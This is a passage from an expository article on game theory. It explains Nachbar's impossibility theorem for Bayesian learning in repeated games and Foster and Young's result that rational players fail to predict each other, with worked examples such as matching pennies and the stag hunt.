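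The first case excludes the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, always defecting is an impatient player's best response to any belief, so the players' sets can easily contain that strategy.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin, an opposing strategy such that a player who learned to predict it would find that her own strategy was a mistake. CS ensures that every strategy in the sets has one. In Nachbar's summary, when the sets are learnable and sufficiently rich, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

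The theorem still applies when players widen their beliefs to include more of the strategies their opponents might use. *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) explains that adding more complicated strategies to a player's belief also makes her best response more complicated. According to *Belief Learning*, if each player believes that the other remembers at most k rounds, the best response needs a memory longer than k. If the players widen their beliefs to cover that longer memory, the best response needs an even longer one. Their beliefs can cover their best responses only by including so many strategies that the players can no longer learn to predict each other's play.

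Zambrano finds the same conflict in games that people play only once. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and each firm's most profitable output is 6 minus half of what it expects its rival to make. Each firm thinks that its rival produces some fixed amount regardless of what the rival believes. But each firm's own output depends on its beliefs, since it makes 4 if it expects 4 and 3 if it expects 6. If each firm instead allows for a rival that reacts to expectations in this way, its own best output depends on what it thinks the rival expects, and the rival does not allow for that. The firms can still be in equilibrium if both expect 4 and produce 4, but each is then certain that the other is not choosing its output by maximizing profit.

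For Kalai and Lehrer's programme, the theorem means that learnability and consistency together require something like an assumption that the players' initial beliefs are in equilibrium. The players need not be certain of each other's strategies, as they would be in a Nash equilibrium, but their beliefs must exclude some simple variants of strategies they think possible. Which variants they may exclude depends on the game.

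### The 1997 version

Nachbar's first version of the theorem, in the 1997 article that grew out of his 1996 paper, reached much the same conclusion in different terms. Nachbar assumed that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies and slightly prefers them. The player chooses a conventional strategy if one is a best response and otherwise goes outside the set. Nachbar then called learnability "conventional prediction" and consistency "conventional optimization".

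In place of CS, Nachbar used *neutrality*, a property of the rule that decides which strategies are conventional in each game. A neutral rule ignores payoffs, treats the two players alike, and does not depend on the names of the actions. It never includes a strategy without its relabelled versions, and giving a player more actions never shrinks that player's conventional set. If the set contains a randomizing strategy, it also contains a pure strategy that plays only actions the randomizing strategy might play. The theorem was that, under a neutral rule, no beliefs allow both conventional prediction and conventional optimization. This holds for impatient players in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant action, and for players of any patience in many of these games. Nachbar concluded in the published abstract that optimizing players with such beliefs end up using strategies that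 their opponents had completely ruled out.

The later definitions are simpler, since CS refers only to the sets in the game at hand and not to a rule covering all games. They are also weaker, except in the pure-strategy requirement. Neutrality required only that the pure strategy play actions the original might play, however rarely, while CS requires that the original play those actions with at least some probability ξ, which is the same for all strategies and histories. Nachbar knows of no interesting case in which this difference matters.

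The stricter demand let him close a gap. When players optimize exactly, randomizing makes no difference, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might end up playing. This need not hold when they optimize only approximately. Suppose a player in matching pennies forecasts correctly but plays the losing side with probability 0.001 in each round. On average, she earns only 0.002 less per round than if she always won. But her strategy might end up playing the losing side in every round, and the pure strategy that always does so earns 2 less per round.

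The 1997 article therefore covered players who optimize approximately with pure strategies, and players who randomize and optimize exactly. It had little on players who both randomize and optimize approximately, apart from a result for impatient players whose strategies are computer programs with coin tosses. Nachbar later showed that the conflict persists when players do both, as long as ε is small enough, so a little imprecision does not avoid it. The later theorem also applies to slightly more games and uses a weaker standard of prediction, which lets forecasts keep failing in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

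### Fictitious play as an inconsistent model

Fictitious play is the best-known model that does not satisfy consistency. Each player assumes that the other chooses every move independently, with fixed but unknown probabilities. How patient a player is does not affect her play, because she believes that her moves cannot affect the other's later moves.

The set of fixed-bias strategies is learnable and satisfies CS, but it isn't consistent. A player who best-responds plays Heads when her forecast is on one side of one half and Tails when it is on the other. Her moves depend on the history, so she is not tossing a coin of fixed bias. The same is true of her opponent, so each wrongly believes that the other is the less sophisticated player.

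Much of what an observer could measure still converges. In two-player games with two actions per player, the players' action frequencies and their forecasts both converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In matching pennies, the frequencies of the four pairs of moves also converge, to a quarter each. Only the order of the moves would show an observer that the players are not tossing coins, because it has patterns that real coin tosses would not.

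In other games, the frequencies of action pairs can be badly wrong. In one such game, both players want to match, and each earns 1 if they do and −1 if they don't. Player 1 starts as if she had seen 1 Heads and 0.5 Tails, and player 2 as if he had seen 0.5 Heads and 1 Tails.

| Round | Player 1's forecast of Heads | Player 1 plays | Player 2's forecast of Heads | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
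| 1 | 0.67 | Heads | 0.33 | Tails |
| 2 | 0.40 | Tails | 0.60 | Heads |
| 3 | 0.57 | Heads | 0.43 | Tails |
| 4 | 0.44 | Tails | 0.56 | Heads |

This continues forever. Each player chooses Heads half the time, and both forecasts approach one half, which is an equilibrium of the stage game. But the players never match, so each loses 1 in every round, whereas if they tossed coins they would match in half of all rounds and earn 0 on average.

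With more players or more actions, even the individual frequencies can fail to settle, as Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s. Nachbar finds it more disturbing that in such cases play follows cycles that are obvious to an outside observer but that the players never detect. The players cannot detect these cycles because they have ruled out in advance any opponent who follows one.

Players whose beliefs are inconsistent with their opponents' strategies can still approach equilibrium. *Belief Learning* reports that if the players in fictitious play optimize only approximately, their behaviour (not just its frequencies) comes close to equilibrium in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies, and in several other classes of games. These players are still wrong about each other's strategies, but the strategies settle down to something their forecasts can match. Nachbar's theorem therefore leaves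 convergence possible but rules out a certain way of justifying it.

### A maxim that defeats itself

It is tempting to blame the naivety of fictitious play and to ask for better beliefs. A natural principle would be "whatever is optimal for me I should believe possible for my opponent". Nachbar argues that a strong version of this principle is paradoxical, and illustrates it with a variant of the game of chicken:

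| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: X** | 0, 0 | 10, 9 |
| **Player 1: Y** | 9, 10 | 1, 1 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Because the game is symmetric, the obvious counterpart of any strategy s for player 1 is the same strategy played by player 2. Suppose s is pure and is player 1's best response. Suppose also that she follows the maxim, so her belief would let her learn to predict an opponent who also plays s.

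If he did play s, the two would make the same choice in every round, and she would earn 0 or 1 each time. She would come to predict this. But a player who best-responds always expects to earn at least 5, because if she thinks he will play X with probability p, she expects 10(1 − p) from X and 1 + 8p from Y, and these are never both below 5. So s could not have been a best response to a belief that would let her learn to predict s.

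This argument applies to every pure strategy, and every belief has a pure best response, so no belief satisfies the maxim. A player can't overcome her naivety by thinking harder about what her opponent might be doing, because she will still settle on a strategy that she could not learn to predict if he played it.

The paradox depends on reading "believe possible" as "be able to learn to predict". A player could believe the strategy possible in some weaker sense, but it is hard to see what she would gain from that if her forecasts would still be wrong against an opponent who used it.

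### Which requirement to give up

Nachbar would like to keep consistency if possible, and he would also keep learnability. If a player thinks her opponent might use a strategy, her belief should let her recognize it when she meets it. Otherwise she may reach a point in the game where she wishes she could discard her prior and start again, which a Bayesian can't do. That leaves CS as the condition to question.

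The main objection to CS is that it ignores payoffs. A player who knows her opponent's payoffs has some idea of what he will do, and might reasonably rule out strategies that would give him low payoffs, however simple they are.

In his earlier paper, Nachbar replied that excluding dominated strategies, an obvious way to use payoffs, would change nothing in many of the games he considers, because no strategy is even weakly dominated in matching pennies or the other two-action games. By 2003 he was more cautious. He called the payoff-free definition "arguably too strong", defended it as a natural benchmark, and conceded that a convincing theory of how players form beliefs would take payoffs into account. Under such a theory, he wrote, a prudent player might have beliefs that violate CS. His survey in *Belief Learning* leaves open whether a weaker set of conditions could be satisfied and still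 be interesting.

How much the objection matters depends on the game. In matching pennies, the relabelled copy that defeats player 1 is what player 2 would like to play, so she has no reason, based on his payoffs, to rule it out. In a game where both players want to match, the copy that always mismatches her hurts him as much as her, and as Norman objects, an optimizing opponent would not keep playing it.

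## How Nachbar's theorem is proved

The relabelled copy that defeats player 1 in matching pennies is an example of an evil twin. Most of the proof consists of finding an evil twin for every strategy a player might use. Nachbar took the basic argument from his 1997 article and added a new step for strategies that randomize.

### Evil twins

Suppose player 1 uses a strategy σ₁. An opposing strategy σ₂ is an ε-evil twin of σ₁ if σ₁ is not a uniform ε-best response to any belief that would let player 1 learn to predict the play of σ₁ against σ₂. So whatever her prior, if it lets her learn to predict this play, she will reach a point where she expects continuing with σ₁ to earn her over ε less than her best alternative.

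In matching pennies, any best response to a pure strategy is an evil twin of that strategy. Suppose player 1, who wants to match, starts with Heads and then copies whatever player 2 played last. Player 2's best response is to play Tails, Heads, Tails, Heads and so on. Player 1 then plays Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails, and loses every round. Under any belief that lets her learn this pattern, she would eventually be nearly sure of each coming move and could win by matching it, so copying can't be optimal.

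Suppose both players instead earn 1 if their coins differ and −1 if they match. The evil twin of a pure strategy is then the strategy itself because, as in the chicken variant, two players who both use it make the same choice in every round.

A strategy is not necessarily an evil twin of σ₁ just because σ₁ is a bad reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier and δ = 0.9, always defecting is a bad reply to tit-for-tat. It earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 13, while always cooperating earns 30. But a player who always defects may believe that her opponent cooperates in round one and then defects forever, whatever she does. Every forecast she makes along the path of play is correct, and always defecting is a best response to her belief. She is wrong about what would happen if she cooperated, but she never finds out because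 she never cooperates. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an evil twin of always defecting.

### Why evil twins rule out consistency

Suppose that the sets S₁ and S₂ are learnable and that, for some ε above 0, every strategy in either set has an ε-evil twin in the other. Let σ₁ be any strategy in S₁ and σ₂ its twin in S₂. Because the sets are learnable, player 1's belief lets her learn to predict the play of σ₁ and σ₂. By the definition of an evil twin, σ₁ is then not a uniform ε-best response to her belief. Since σ₁ was arbitrary, S₁ contains no uniform ε-best response to that belief, so the sets are not consistent.

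The argument does not require player 2 to actually play σ₂. Learnability requires player 1 to give positive probability to every finite history that σ₁ and σ₂ can produce, and after one of those histories σ₁ is a poor choice given her own updated forecast. For example, suppose she always plays Heads and gives a weight of 0.01 to an opponent who always plays Tails. She must then think a long run of Tails is possible, and after such a run she would expect to lose every round. This violates the uniform standard, however unlikely she thought the run was at the start.

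The same ε also has to work for every strategy's twin. Consistency requires a uniform ε-best response for every ε above 0, so one ε for which none exists is enough to refute it. If the loss against the twin could shrink towards zero from one strategy to the next, the set might still contain a uniform ε-best response for every ε.

### Why the opponent's set contains a twin

It remains to show that sets satisfying the diversity condition CS contain the twins. For a pure strategy s₁ of player 1, the twin should answer each action with an action that makes the first a mistake, and a relabelled copy of s₁ can do this.

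Nachbar uses two relabellings. One answers each of player 1's actions with the action that gives her the most reason to regret it, where regret is the difference between the best payoff she could have had against that answer and the payoff she got. The other answers with the action that gives her the lowest payoff. In matching pennies the two are the same, but they differ in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together:

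| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 chooses Stag, both relabellings give Hare as the response, and she gets 0 when she could have had 1. If she chooses Hare, the lowest-payoff response is Hare, which gives her 1 and no regret. The response that gives her the most regret is Stag, because she gets 2 when she could have had 5.

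For either relabelling, by the second part of CS, S₂ contains an opponent who gives these answers in a share of rounds that tends to 1. The proof uses caution and symmetry only here. The same step works with the players exchanged, so neither player has a nearly optimal strategy in her set. The 1997 article proved this only for a player with no more actions than her opponent.

### Players who care mostly about the present

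Against such an opponent, s₁ is a mistake in the current round. Whether he is an evil twin depends on how much player 1 cares about later rounds. The case of an impatient player is simpler.

Each of her actions has a largest regret that it can cause, and w is the smallest of these numbers. Whatever she plays, the opponent therefore has an action that causes her a regret of at least w. In the stag hunt, Stag can cause a regret of up to 1 and Hare a regret of up to 3, so w is 1. In matching pennies, w is 2. If some action is weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does, it never causes regret and w is 0. Nachbar therefore assumes that neither player has a weakly dominant action, which makes w positive.

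Let D be the difference between player 1's highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. If she learns to predict the opponent, there are rounds in which he gives the relabelled answer and she gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − η, for η as small as one likes. Both things happen in a share of rounds that tends to 1, so they must often happen together. In such a round, playing as s₁ does instead of choosing the best reply costs her at least w with probability 1 − η. With the remaining probability it might gain her up to D. From the next round on, the best possible future is worth at most δD/(1 − δ) more than the worst. Following s₁ therefore falls short of the best she could do by at least

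(1 − η)w − ηD − δD/(1 − δ).

For small η this is positive whenever δ is below w/(w + D). The threshold is one half in matching pennies, where D is 2, and one sixth in the stag hunt, where D is 5. With δ = 0.25 and η = 0.01 in matching pennies, the shortfall is at least 1.98 − 0.02 − 0.67, or about 1.29. The bound doesn't depend on which pure strategy she uses, so the same ε works for all the twins.

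### Players of any patience

When δ is large, the future term dominates the others and the bound is uninformative. Nachbar attributes this to how little learning requires. Player 1 learns to predict only the actual path of play, so she may correctly foresee low payoffs in the near future and accept them because she wrongly expects high payoffs later.

Suppose she always hunts stag, her opponent always hunts hare, and δ is 0.9. She earns 0 a round, but hunting hare would guarantee her 1 a round, for a discounted total of 10. She may believe, though, that he will join her if she persists, and that she will then earn 5 a round, worth 50 from that point on. If she expects to wait 15 more rounds, persisting is worth 0.9¹⁵ × 50, or about 10.3, so she is right to persist. If she expects to wait 16, it is worth only about 9.3, and she should switch to hare.

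She could keep forecasting the next round accurately by repeatedly postponing the date on which she expects him to join her. But a player who learns to predict becomes accurate over any fixed number of rounds ahead, not only the next one. Eventually she must be nearly sure that he will play Hare for 16 more rounds, and by then the payoff she expects from his joining her later is too small to justify the wait.

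The general argument compares two payoffs. Player 1's minmax payoff m is the lowest expected payoff her opponent can hold her to in one round if she knows the probabilities he is using and best-responds. Her pure maxmin payoff M is the highest payoff she can guarantee with a single action, whatever he plays. In matching pennies, he can hold her to 0 by tossing a fair coin, so m is 0. Either action can lose, so M is −1. M is never greater than m, and Nachbar's condition for patient players is that M is strictly less than m for both.

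Whatever a player forecasts for a round, some action gives her an expected payoff of at least m. She can choose such an action in every round, so if she best-responds, she always expects a total discounted payoff of at least m/(1 − δ), an average of at least m a round. But against an opponent who answers each of her actions with the one that gives her the lowest payoff, she earns at most M a round.

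Suppose she has reached a point where she forecasts each of the opponent's next ℓ moves with a probability of at least 1 − η. The chance she gives to the whole stretch is then at least p = (1 − η)^ℓ. To be as generous as possible to s₁, suppose that she earns her highest possible payoff, ū, in every round if that stretch does not occur, and in every round after it in any case. She still expects at most

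(1 − δ^ℓ)/(1 − δ) × [pM + (1 − p)ū] + δ^ℓ/(1 − δ) × ū.

Making ℓ large shrinks the last term, and then making η small brings p close to 1. The expression then approaches M/(1 − δ), so s₁ eventually falls short of a best response by at least an amount close to (m − M)/(1 − δ).

Take matching pennies with δ = 0.9, a stretch of 20 rounds, and forecasts that are each at least 99.9 per cent sure. Then p is 0.999²⁰, about 0.980. The 20 rounds have a total discounted weight of (1 − 0.9²⁰)/0.1, about 8.78, and all the rounds after them have a weight of about 1.22. Player 1 expects at most

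8.78 × (−0.980 + 0.020) + 1.22 ≈ −7.2.

A best response would give her an expected payoff of at least 0. Even if she wins every round after the twentieth, she should not have been using s₁.

The more patient a player is, the more rounds ahead she must forecast accurately. If her forecasts are almost certain, seven rounds are enough to make the expected total negative when δ is 0.9, but 69 are needed when δ is 0.99. Learnability provides accurate stretches of any length, so the argument works for every discount factor below 1. Nachbar remarks that a single long enough stretch would be sufficient. The proof therefore needs much less than accurate forecasts in nearly every round.

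In the 1997 article, Nachbar used the opponent who maximizes regret for patient players too, and had to assume that this opponent also holds player 1 below her minmax payoff. The later theorem uses the opponent who minimizes her payoff, which requires a weaker assumption, so it covers slightly more games.

### Strategies that randomize

Relabelling does not produce an evil twin for a strategy that randomizes, because the opponent cannot predict which action will be drawn. If player 1 plays 50:50 in matching pennies, swapping the labels on her strategy gives another 50:50 strategy, and playing 50:50 is a best response to that. Her strategy does have an evil twin, such as always playing Heads, because a player who learned to predict that would stop randomizing. But for a more complicated strategy, finding the opponent's most damaging response requires calculating the strategy's probabilities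 after every history, not just relabelling its actions.

Nachbar avoids the problem by replacing the randomizing strategy with a pure one. The first part of CS guarantees that for every σ₁ in S₁, the set also contains a pure strategy s₁ that always plays an action to which σ₁ gives a probability above some fixed ξ. He then proves a lemma: if σ₁ is a uniform ε-best response to a belief, then s₁ is within

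ε/((1 − δ)ξ)

of the best achievable payoff after every history she thinks possible.

To see why, consider a history at which s₁ plays action a. Let V be the best payoff player 1 could expect from there, and let J be what she would expect if she played a now and followed σ₁ afterwards. Since σ₁ plays a with a probability above ξ, and nothing else it does can be worth more than V, its expected payoff is at most ξJ + (1 − ξ)V. It is also at least V − ε, because σ₁ is nearly optimal. Putting these together,

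V − J ≤ ε/ξ.

Playing a for one round therefore lowers her payoff by at most ε/ξ. If she follows s₁ for two rounds before returning to σ₁, the second round adds at most δε/ξ to the loss, the third adds at most δ²ε/ξ, and so on. The total loss from following s₁ forever is at most ε/((1 − δ)ξ). Discounting keeps this sum finite and makes losses in the distant future negligible.

The argument about twins shows that every pure strategy in S₁ falls at least ε′ short of the best achievable payoff at some point. If σ₁ were a uniform ε-best response with ε below ε′(1 − δ)ξ, then by the lemma its pure neighbour s₁ would be within ε′ of the best payoff everywhere, which is impossible. So no randomizing strategy in S₁ is a uniform ε-best response for such an ε either.

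In the three-strategy example from matching pennies, with δ = 0.9, the pure neighbours of 50:50 are always Heads and always Tails. ξ can be anything below one half and ε′ anything below 10, so 50:50 is not a uniform ε-best response for any ε below 0.5. The true shortfall is larger, because after a long run of Heads from player 2, player 1 expects nearly 10 from playing Heads forever and 0 from tossing a coin. The lemma's bound is less precise because it applies to every randomizing strategy.

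The 1997 proof had no such lemma. It relied on a fact that Nachbar proved for exact optimizers and that fails for approximate ones, as in the earlier example of the player who picks the losing side with probability 0.001. When δ is 0.9, she loses 0.02 over the whole game, while the pure strategy that always picks the losing side loses 20. With ξ just below 0.001, the new lemma gives a bound of about 200, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 20. With ξ = 0.4, the same ε of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.5. The proof therefore depends on CS requiring one ξ for all strategies and histories, which neutrality did not require.

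Nachbar had another method for strategies that computer programs can carry out by tossing coins. The opponent's program simulates player 1's program, following both branches at each coin toss, until it has a good estimate of the probability of each action. It then plays the response that she would regret most, given those probabilities. This produces a twin for the randomizing strategy directly, but the proof covered only impatient players, except in a few games such as matching pennies. The lemma extends the result to patient players, provided that the set contains the pure neighbours. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem by using a class in which some randomizing strategies have no pure neighbours.

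### Games the proof covers and games it does not

A game's payoffs determine whether the proof applies to it. The table covers the chicken variant from the previous section, the stag hunt above, and a battle of the sexes in which the players want to meet but prefer different places. In the last game, each player earns 2 if they meet at the place that player prefers, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they don't meet.

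| Game | Weakly dominant action | M | m | Players the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | No | −1 | 0 | Any patience |
| Rock–paper–scissors (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) | No | −1 | 0 | Any patience |
| Battle of the sexes | No | 0 | 2/3 | Any patience |
| Chicken variant | No | 1 | 5 | Any patience |
| Stag hunt | No | 1 | 1 | Impatient only |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 1 | 1 | None |

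The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma because a player never regrets defecting, so w is 0 and always defecting has no evil twin at any discount factor. A player can always believe that her opponent's moves do not depend on hers, predict them perfectly, and still find defecting optimal.

All three of Nachbar's conditions can therefore hold together. Suppose each player believes that the other either always cooperates or always defects, with any weights on the two. Each learns which after one round, the two constant strategies satisfy CS, and always defecting is a best response. Nachbar notes that if only one player has a weakly dominant action, at least that player can satisfy consistency when δ is low by playing that action forever.

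The stag hunt is harder to classify. Always Stag has an evil twin however patient the players are, because an opponent who always hunts hare holds its user to 0, below her minmax payoff of 1. It is harder to tell whether Always Hare has one. The opponent who minimizes the payoff of a player using Always Hare gives her 1, the most she can get against him. The opponent who maximizes her regret hunts stag, but she may keep hunting hare if she thinks he would stop cooperating as soon as she switched. Nachbar wrote in 2003 that it was unclear whether the condition M < m is necessary. He knew of no game without weakly dominant actions that fails this condition and allows learnability, consistency and CS to hold together.

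This can happen in the stag hunt itself if players are patient and their beliefs may include strategies outside the sets, as Nachbar's definitions permit. Let δ be 0.9 and let each set contain only always Stag and always Hare. Player 1 believes that her opponent has a 1 per cent chance of starting with Stag and otherwise starts with Hare. She also believes that he will repeat his first move for as long as she repeats hers, and will play Hare forever once she changes. If both players use constant strategies, her forecasts are exactly right from round two onwards.

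Always Hare is a best response to this belief. It earns 10 if he starts with Hare and 20 if he starts with Stag, an expected 10.1. If he starts with Stag and she then switches to join him, she expects 5 from the first joint hunt and 1 a round after that. This totals 14, less than the 20 from staying with Hare. If she starts with Stag, she earns 50 if he does the same. Otherwise she earns 0 in the first round and 1 a round after that, a total of 9. Her expected payoff from starting with Stag is therefore 9.41. If player 2 has the same belief about her, always Hare is a best response for him too, and the sets are learnable, consistent and diverse.

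The example depends on her fear of an opponent who punishes any change, though neither set contains one. If she thought only the two constant strategies possible, she would switch to Stag as soon as she saw him play it, so always Hare would no longer be a best response. Always Stag would also fail, because she would switch to Hare on seeing Hare, so the sets would again be inconsistent. The condition M < m excludes examples that depend on such fears, because a player held to M a round can do better by best-responding to her forecasts in each round, whatever she fears her opponent will do in return.

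## Foster and Young: players who do not know each other's payoffs

Players often don't know each other's payoffs, which weakens the objection that Nachbar's diversity condition ignores payoffs. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) assume that players lack this knowledge and place almost no restriction on their beliefs. They prove that in games close to matching pennies, players who optimize exactly do not learn to predict each other.

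### Matching pennies for prizes

In their example, two players meet once a day to play matching pennies for prizes that depend on which coins they show:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | Player 2 buys player 1 an ice cream cone | Player 1 buys player 2 a Coke |
| **Player 1: Tails** | Player 1 buys player 2 a bag of chips | Player 2 buys player 1 a milk shake |

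Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for one. If they played for a dollar instead, and each valued every dollar equally, they could both work out that the equilibrium is 50:50 and forecast each other correctly from the start.

Suppose for now that both care only about the present round, and that the first ten rounds went like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
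|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
| Player 2 | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

Player 2 seems to be alternating, so player 1 expects Tails in round 11 and plays Tails to match it. But if player 2 is also good at forecasting, he expects her to play Tails and plays Heads, so her forecast is wrong.

If both players forecast well, each plays a best reply to what the other is about to do. In matching pennies, no two moves played with certainty are best replies to each other. So if both forecasts are good, at least one player must be about to randomize, and the other must expect it.

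### Why randomizing does not help

A rational player randomizes only if Heads and Tails are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose that after these ten rounds player 2 thinks player 1 will play Heads with probability 0.127. Foster and Young write out what his indifference would require, where u is the value he puts on each outcome:

0.127 u(buying a cone) + 0.873 u(eating chips) = 0.127 u(drinking a Coke) + 0.873 u(buying a shake).

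He is indifferent between Heads and Tails only if the difference in his payoff between drinking a Coke and buying a cone is 873/127, or about 6.874, times the difference between eating chips and buying a shake. If it is 6.9 times as large, he plays Tails for certain, and if it is 6.8 times as large, he plays Heads.

His tastes need not satisfy this equation. His forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten rounds of matching pennies can go in only 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, so he has at most about a million possible forecasts for round 11. Each would leave him indifferent only if his tastes had one exact ratio. If his tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they have any of those ratios is zero. The same is true in every other round, so with probability one he is never indifferent.

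The argument requires that a player's forecasts do not depend on his own tastes. Otherwise, player 2 could, whatever his tastes, hold a forecast that made him indifferent between his actions. Foster and Young justify the requirement by assuming that the players' tastes are independent draws. Player 2 then learns nothing about player 1's tastes from his own, and player 1 cannot react to player 2's tastes because she does not know them.

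This also rules out a simple way around Nachbar's theorem, in which each player is certain from the start that the other will play 50:50. In equilibrium, player 1 must play Heads with the probability that leaves player 2 indifferent between his two actions, which depends on his payoffs. If winning rather than losing is worth 2 to him when she plays Heads and 3 when she plays Tails, she must play Heads 60 per cent of the time, but she can't work this out without knowing his payoffs.

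Foster and Young credit the indifference argument to James Jordan, who used it in *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993) to show that players who look only one round ahead cannot learn equilibria in which they must randomize. Foster and Young added that such players also cannot learn to predict each other, and extended both results to players with any degree of patience.

### The theorem

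The general model starts with an ordinary stage game and adds a small random amount ω to every payoff. For matching pennies this gives

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 1 + ω₁₁, −1 + ω′₁₁ | −1 + ω₁₂, 1 + ω′₁₂ |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1 + ω₂₁, 1 + ω′₂₁ | 1 + ω₂₂, −1 + ω′₂₂ |

The eight amounts are independent draws from one continuous distribution over the range from −λ/2 to λ/2. The draws happen once, before the first round, and the players then play the resulting game forever. Both players know the distribution and see every move, but each knows only his or her own payoffs.

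The players best-respond to their forecasts after every history. A player learns to predict if the average of her squared forecast errors tends to zero with probability one. A player whose forecasts are completely wrong in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, but right in all others, meets this standard, since she has made only 100 errors after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. She would not meet it if she were completely wrong in every hundredth round forever. The standard is equivalent to the one in Nachbar's later theorem.

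The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium has both players using all of their actions some of the time. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player will fail to learn to predict the other. The players also fail to come close to equilibrium, even in a weak sense. Foster and Young take the set of all pairs of action probabilities that occur in any round of any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and show that the average squared distance between the players' behaviour and this set does not tend to zero.

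The result holds whether or not the players are Bayesian, and whether they are patient or impatient. Bayesian players may have any priors that don't depend on their own payoffs. The result holds even if the players have rational expectations, which Foster and Young suggest are the best possible beliefs. Under rational expectations, each player correctly works out from the moves so far how likely each possible set of payoffs is for the opponent.

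The theorem still holds if the game has extra actions that are always worse than some other action, or extra players who each have one action that is always best. So for any number of players and actions, as long as at least two players have more than one action, there is some game in which prediction fails. It follows that for any finite game one starts with, if the random amounts come from a normal distribution, which can take any value, there is some chance that the payoffs will be close to those of a game in which prediction fails.

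That chance can be very small. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gains 1 by defecting. The random amounts turn it into a game like matching pennies if they make one player want to match and the other want to differ. The argument above then applies to players who care only about the present round. The probability of getting such a game is about one in 15 if the random amounts have a standard deviation of 1, and about one in 10²⁴ if it is 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both players defect forever and predict each other perfectly in nearly all other cases.

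### Why patience makes the proof harder

A patient player may let her opponent win now because she expects something in return. The players might then settle into a fixed pattern that both can predict, with neither randomizing. Suppose the winner in matching pennies gets 4 if player 1 played Heads and 1 if she played Tails, and the loser gets 0. Player 1 plays Heads in every round while player 2 alternates between Heads and Tails, so each wins 4 every other round. Each believes that if he or she departs from the pattern, the other will play Heads with probability 1/5 in every later round, and that the player who departed can then expect at most 0.8 a round.

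With δ = 0.9, player 2 is most tempted to depart from the pattern in a round he is due to lose. By playing Tails he would win 4 at once and then expect 0.8 a round, a discounted total of 11.2, compared with 18.9 if he keeps to the pattern. Player 1 has even less reason to depart. Both players forecast perfectly, and both do so much better by keeping to the pattern that small changes in their payoffs would not change their choices. Players who cared only about the present round could not sustain the pattern, because the loser would always want to switch.

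The pattern works because the prizes are larger when player 1 plays Heads, so the players gain from sharing the larger prizes. The theorem covers only nearly zero-sum games, in which the players can gain almost nothing by sharing, and the proof has to show that this rules out all such patterns.

Indifference is also more complicated for a patient player. For a player who cares only about the present, it is a linear equation in his payoffs, like the one with the Coke and the chips. A patient player must also count the payoffs she expects later, which depend on the plan she would follow, and the best plan depends on her payoffs. A small increase in her payoff from Heads makes Heads more attractive now, but it may also make Tails more attractive if she thinks that playing Tails now will give her better chances to win with Heads later. With δ = 0.9, the present round has only a tenth of the total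 weight, so the two effects could cancel over a whole range of payoffs.

### The proof for matching pennies

Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that both players learn to predict. Then after some history, both are almost certain to forecast each other's action probabilities to within a tiny ε in each of the next m rounds. The proof shows that this can happen only by an exact coincidence in the payoffs. Payoffs here are averages per round, meaning the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ.

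After that history, neither player can expect an average payoff much above zero. Each can guarantee an average of at least −λ/2 by tossing a fair coin every round, so each must expect at least that much. In any round, the two players' true expected payoffs add up to at most λ, because the game is zero-sum apart from the random amounts. Since their forecasts are nearly right, the payoffs they expect for each of the m rounds add up to at most 13λ. If m is large enough that δᵐ is below λ, later rounds add at most another 2λ. When both players have the same discount factor, these bounds mean neither can expect an average of more than about 17λ.

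Foster and Young show that when one player is more patient than the other, each player's expected payoff is still at most a fixed multiple of λ, although the multiple now depends on the discount factors. They argue that the players cannot sustain a trade in which the impatient player wins early and the patient one wins later. The impatient player would reach a point from which she expected to lose, and she would then switch to tossing a coin.

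The players must therefore both be randomizing. With δ = 0.9 for both and λ = 0.001, for example, neither expects an average payoff above about 0.017. If player 1 were nearly certain to play Tails in the next round, player 2 would forecast this. He could then play Heads, win about 1, and toss a fair coin in every later round. Since one round has a weight of 0.1 in the average, he would expect almost 0.1, which is above the limit of 0.017. So player 1 must give both of her actions some probability, and by the same argument so must player 2.

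All four pairs of moves are then possible in the next round. The proof starts with a probability of a bad forecast so low that it remains very low after each of the four. We can therefore repeat the argument for m rounds, whichever pairs occur, so both players randomize in every round.

A player who randomizes after every history for m rounds must regard any sequence of her own moves in those rounds as optimal. In particular, playing Heads m times must be worth the same to her as playing Tails m times, if she plays as well as she can afterwards in both cases. With a₁₁ and a₁₂ as her payoffs from Heads against Heads and against Tails, the first plan is worth

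θ₁a₁₁ + (1 − δᵐ − θ₁)a₁₂ + δᵐR₁.

Here θ₁ is the discounted weight of the rounds in which she expects her opponent to play Heads, and R₁ is the average payoff she expects after round m. The value of the second plan has the same form, with her payoffs from Tails.

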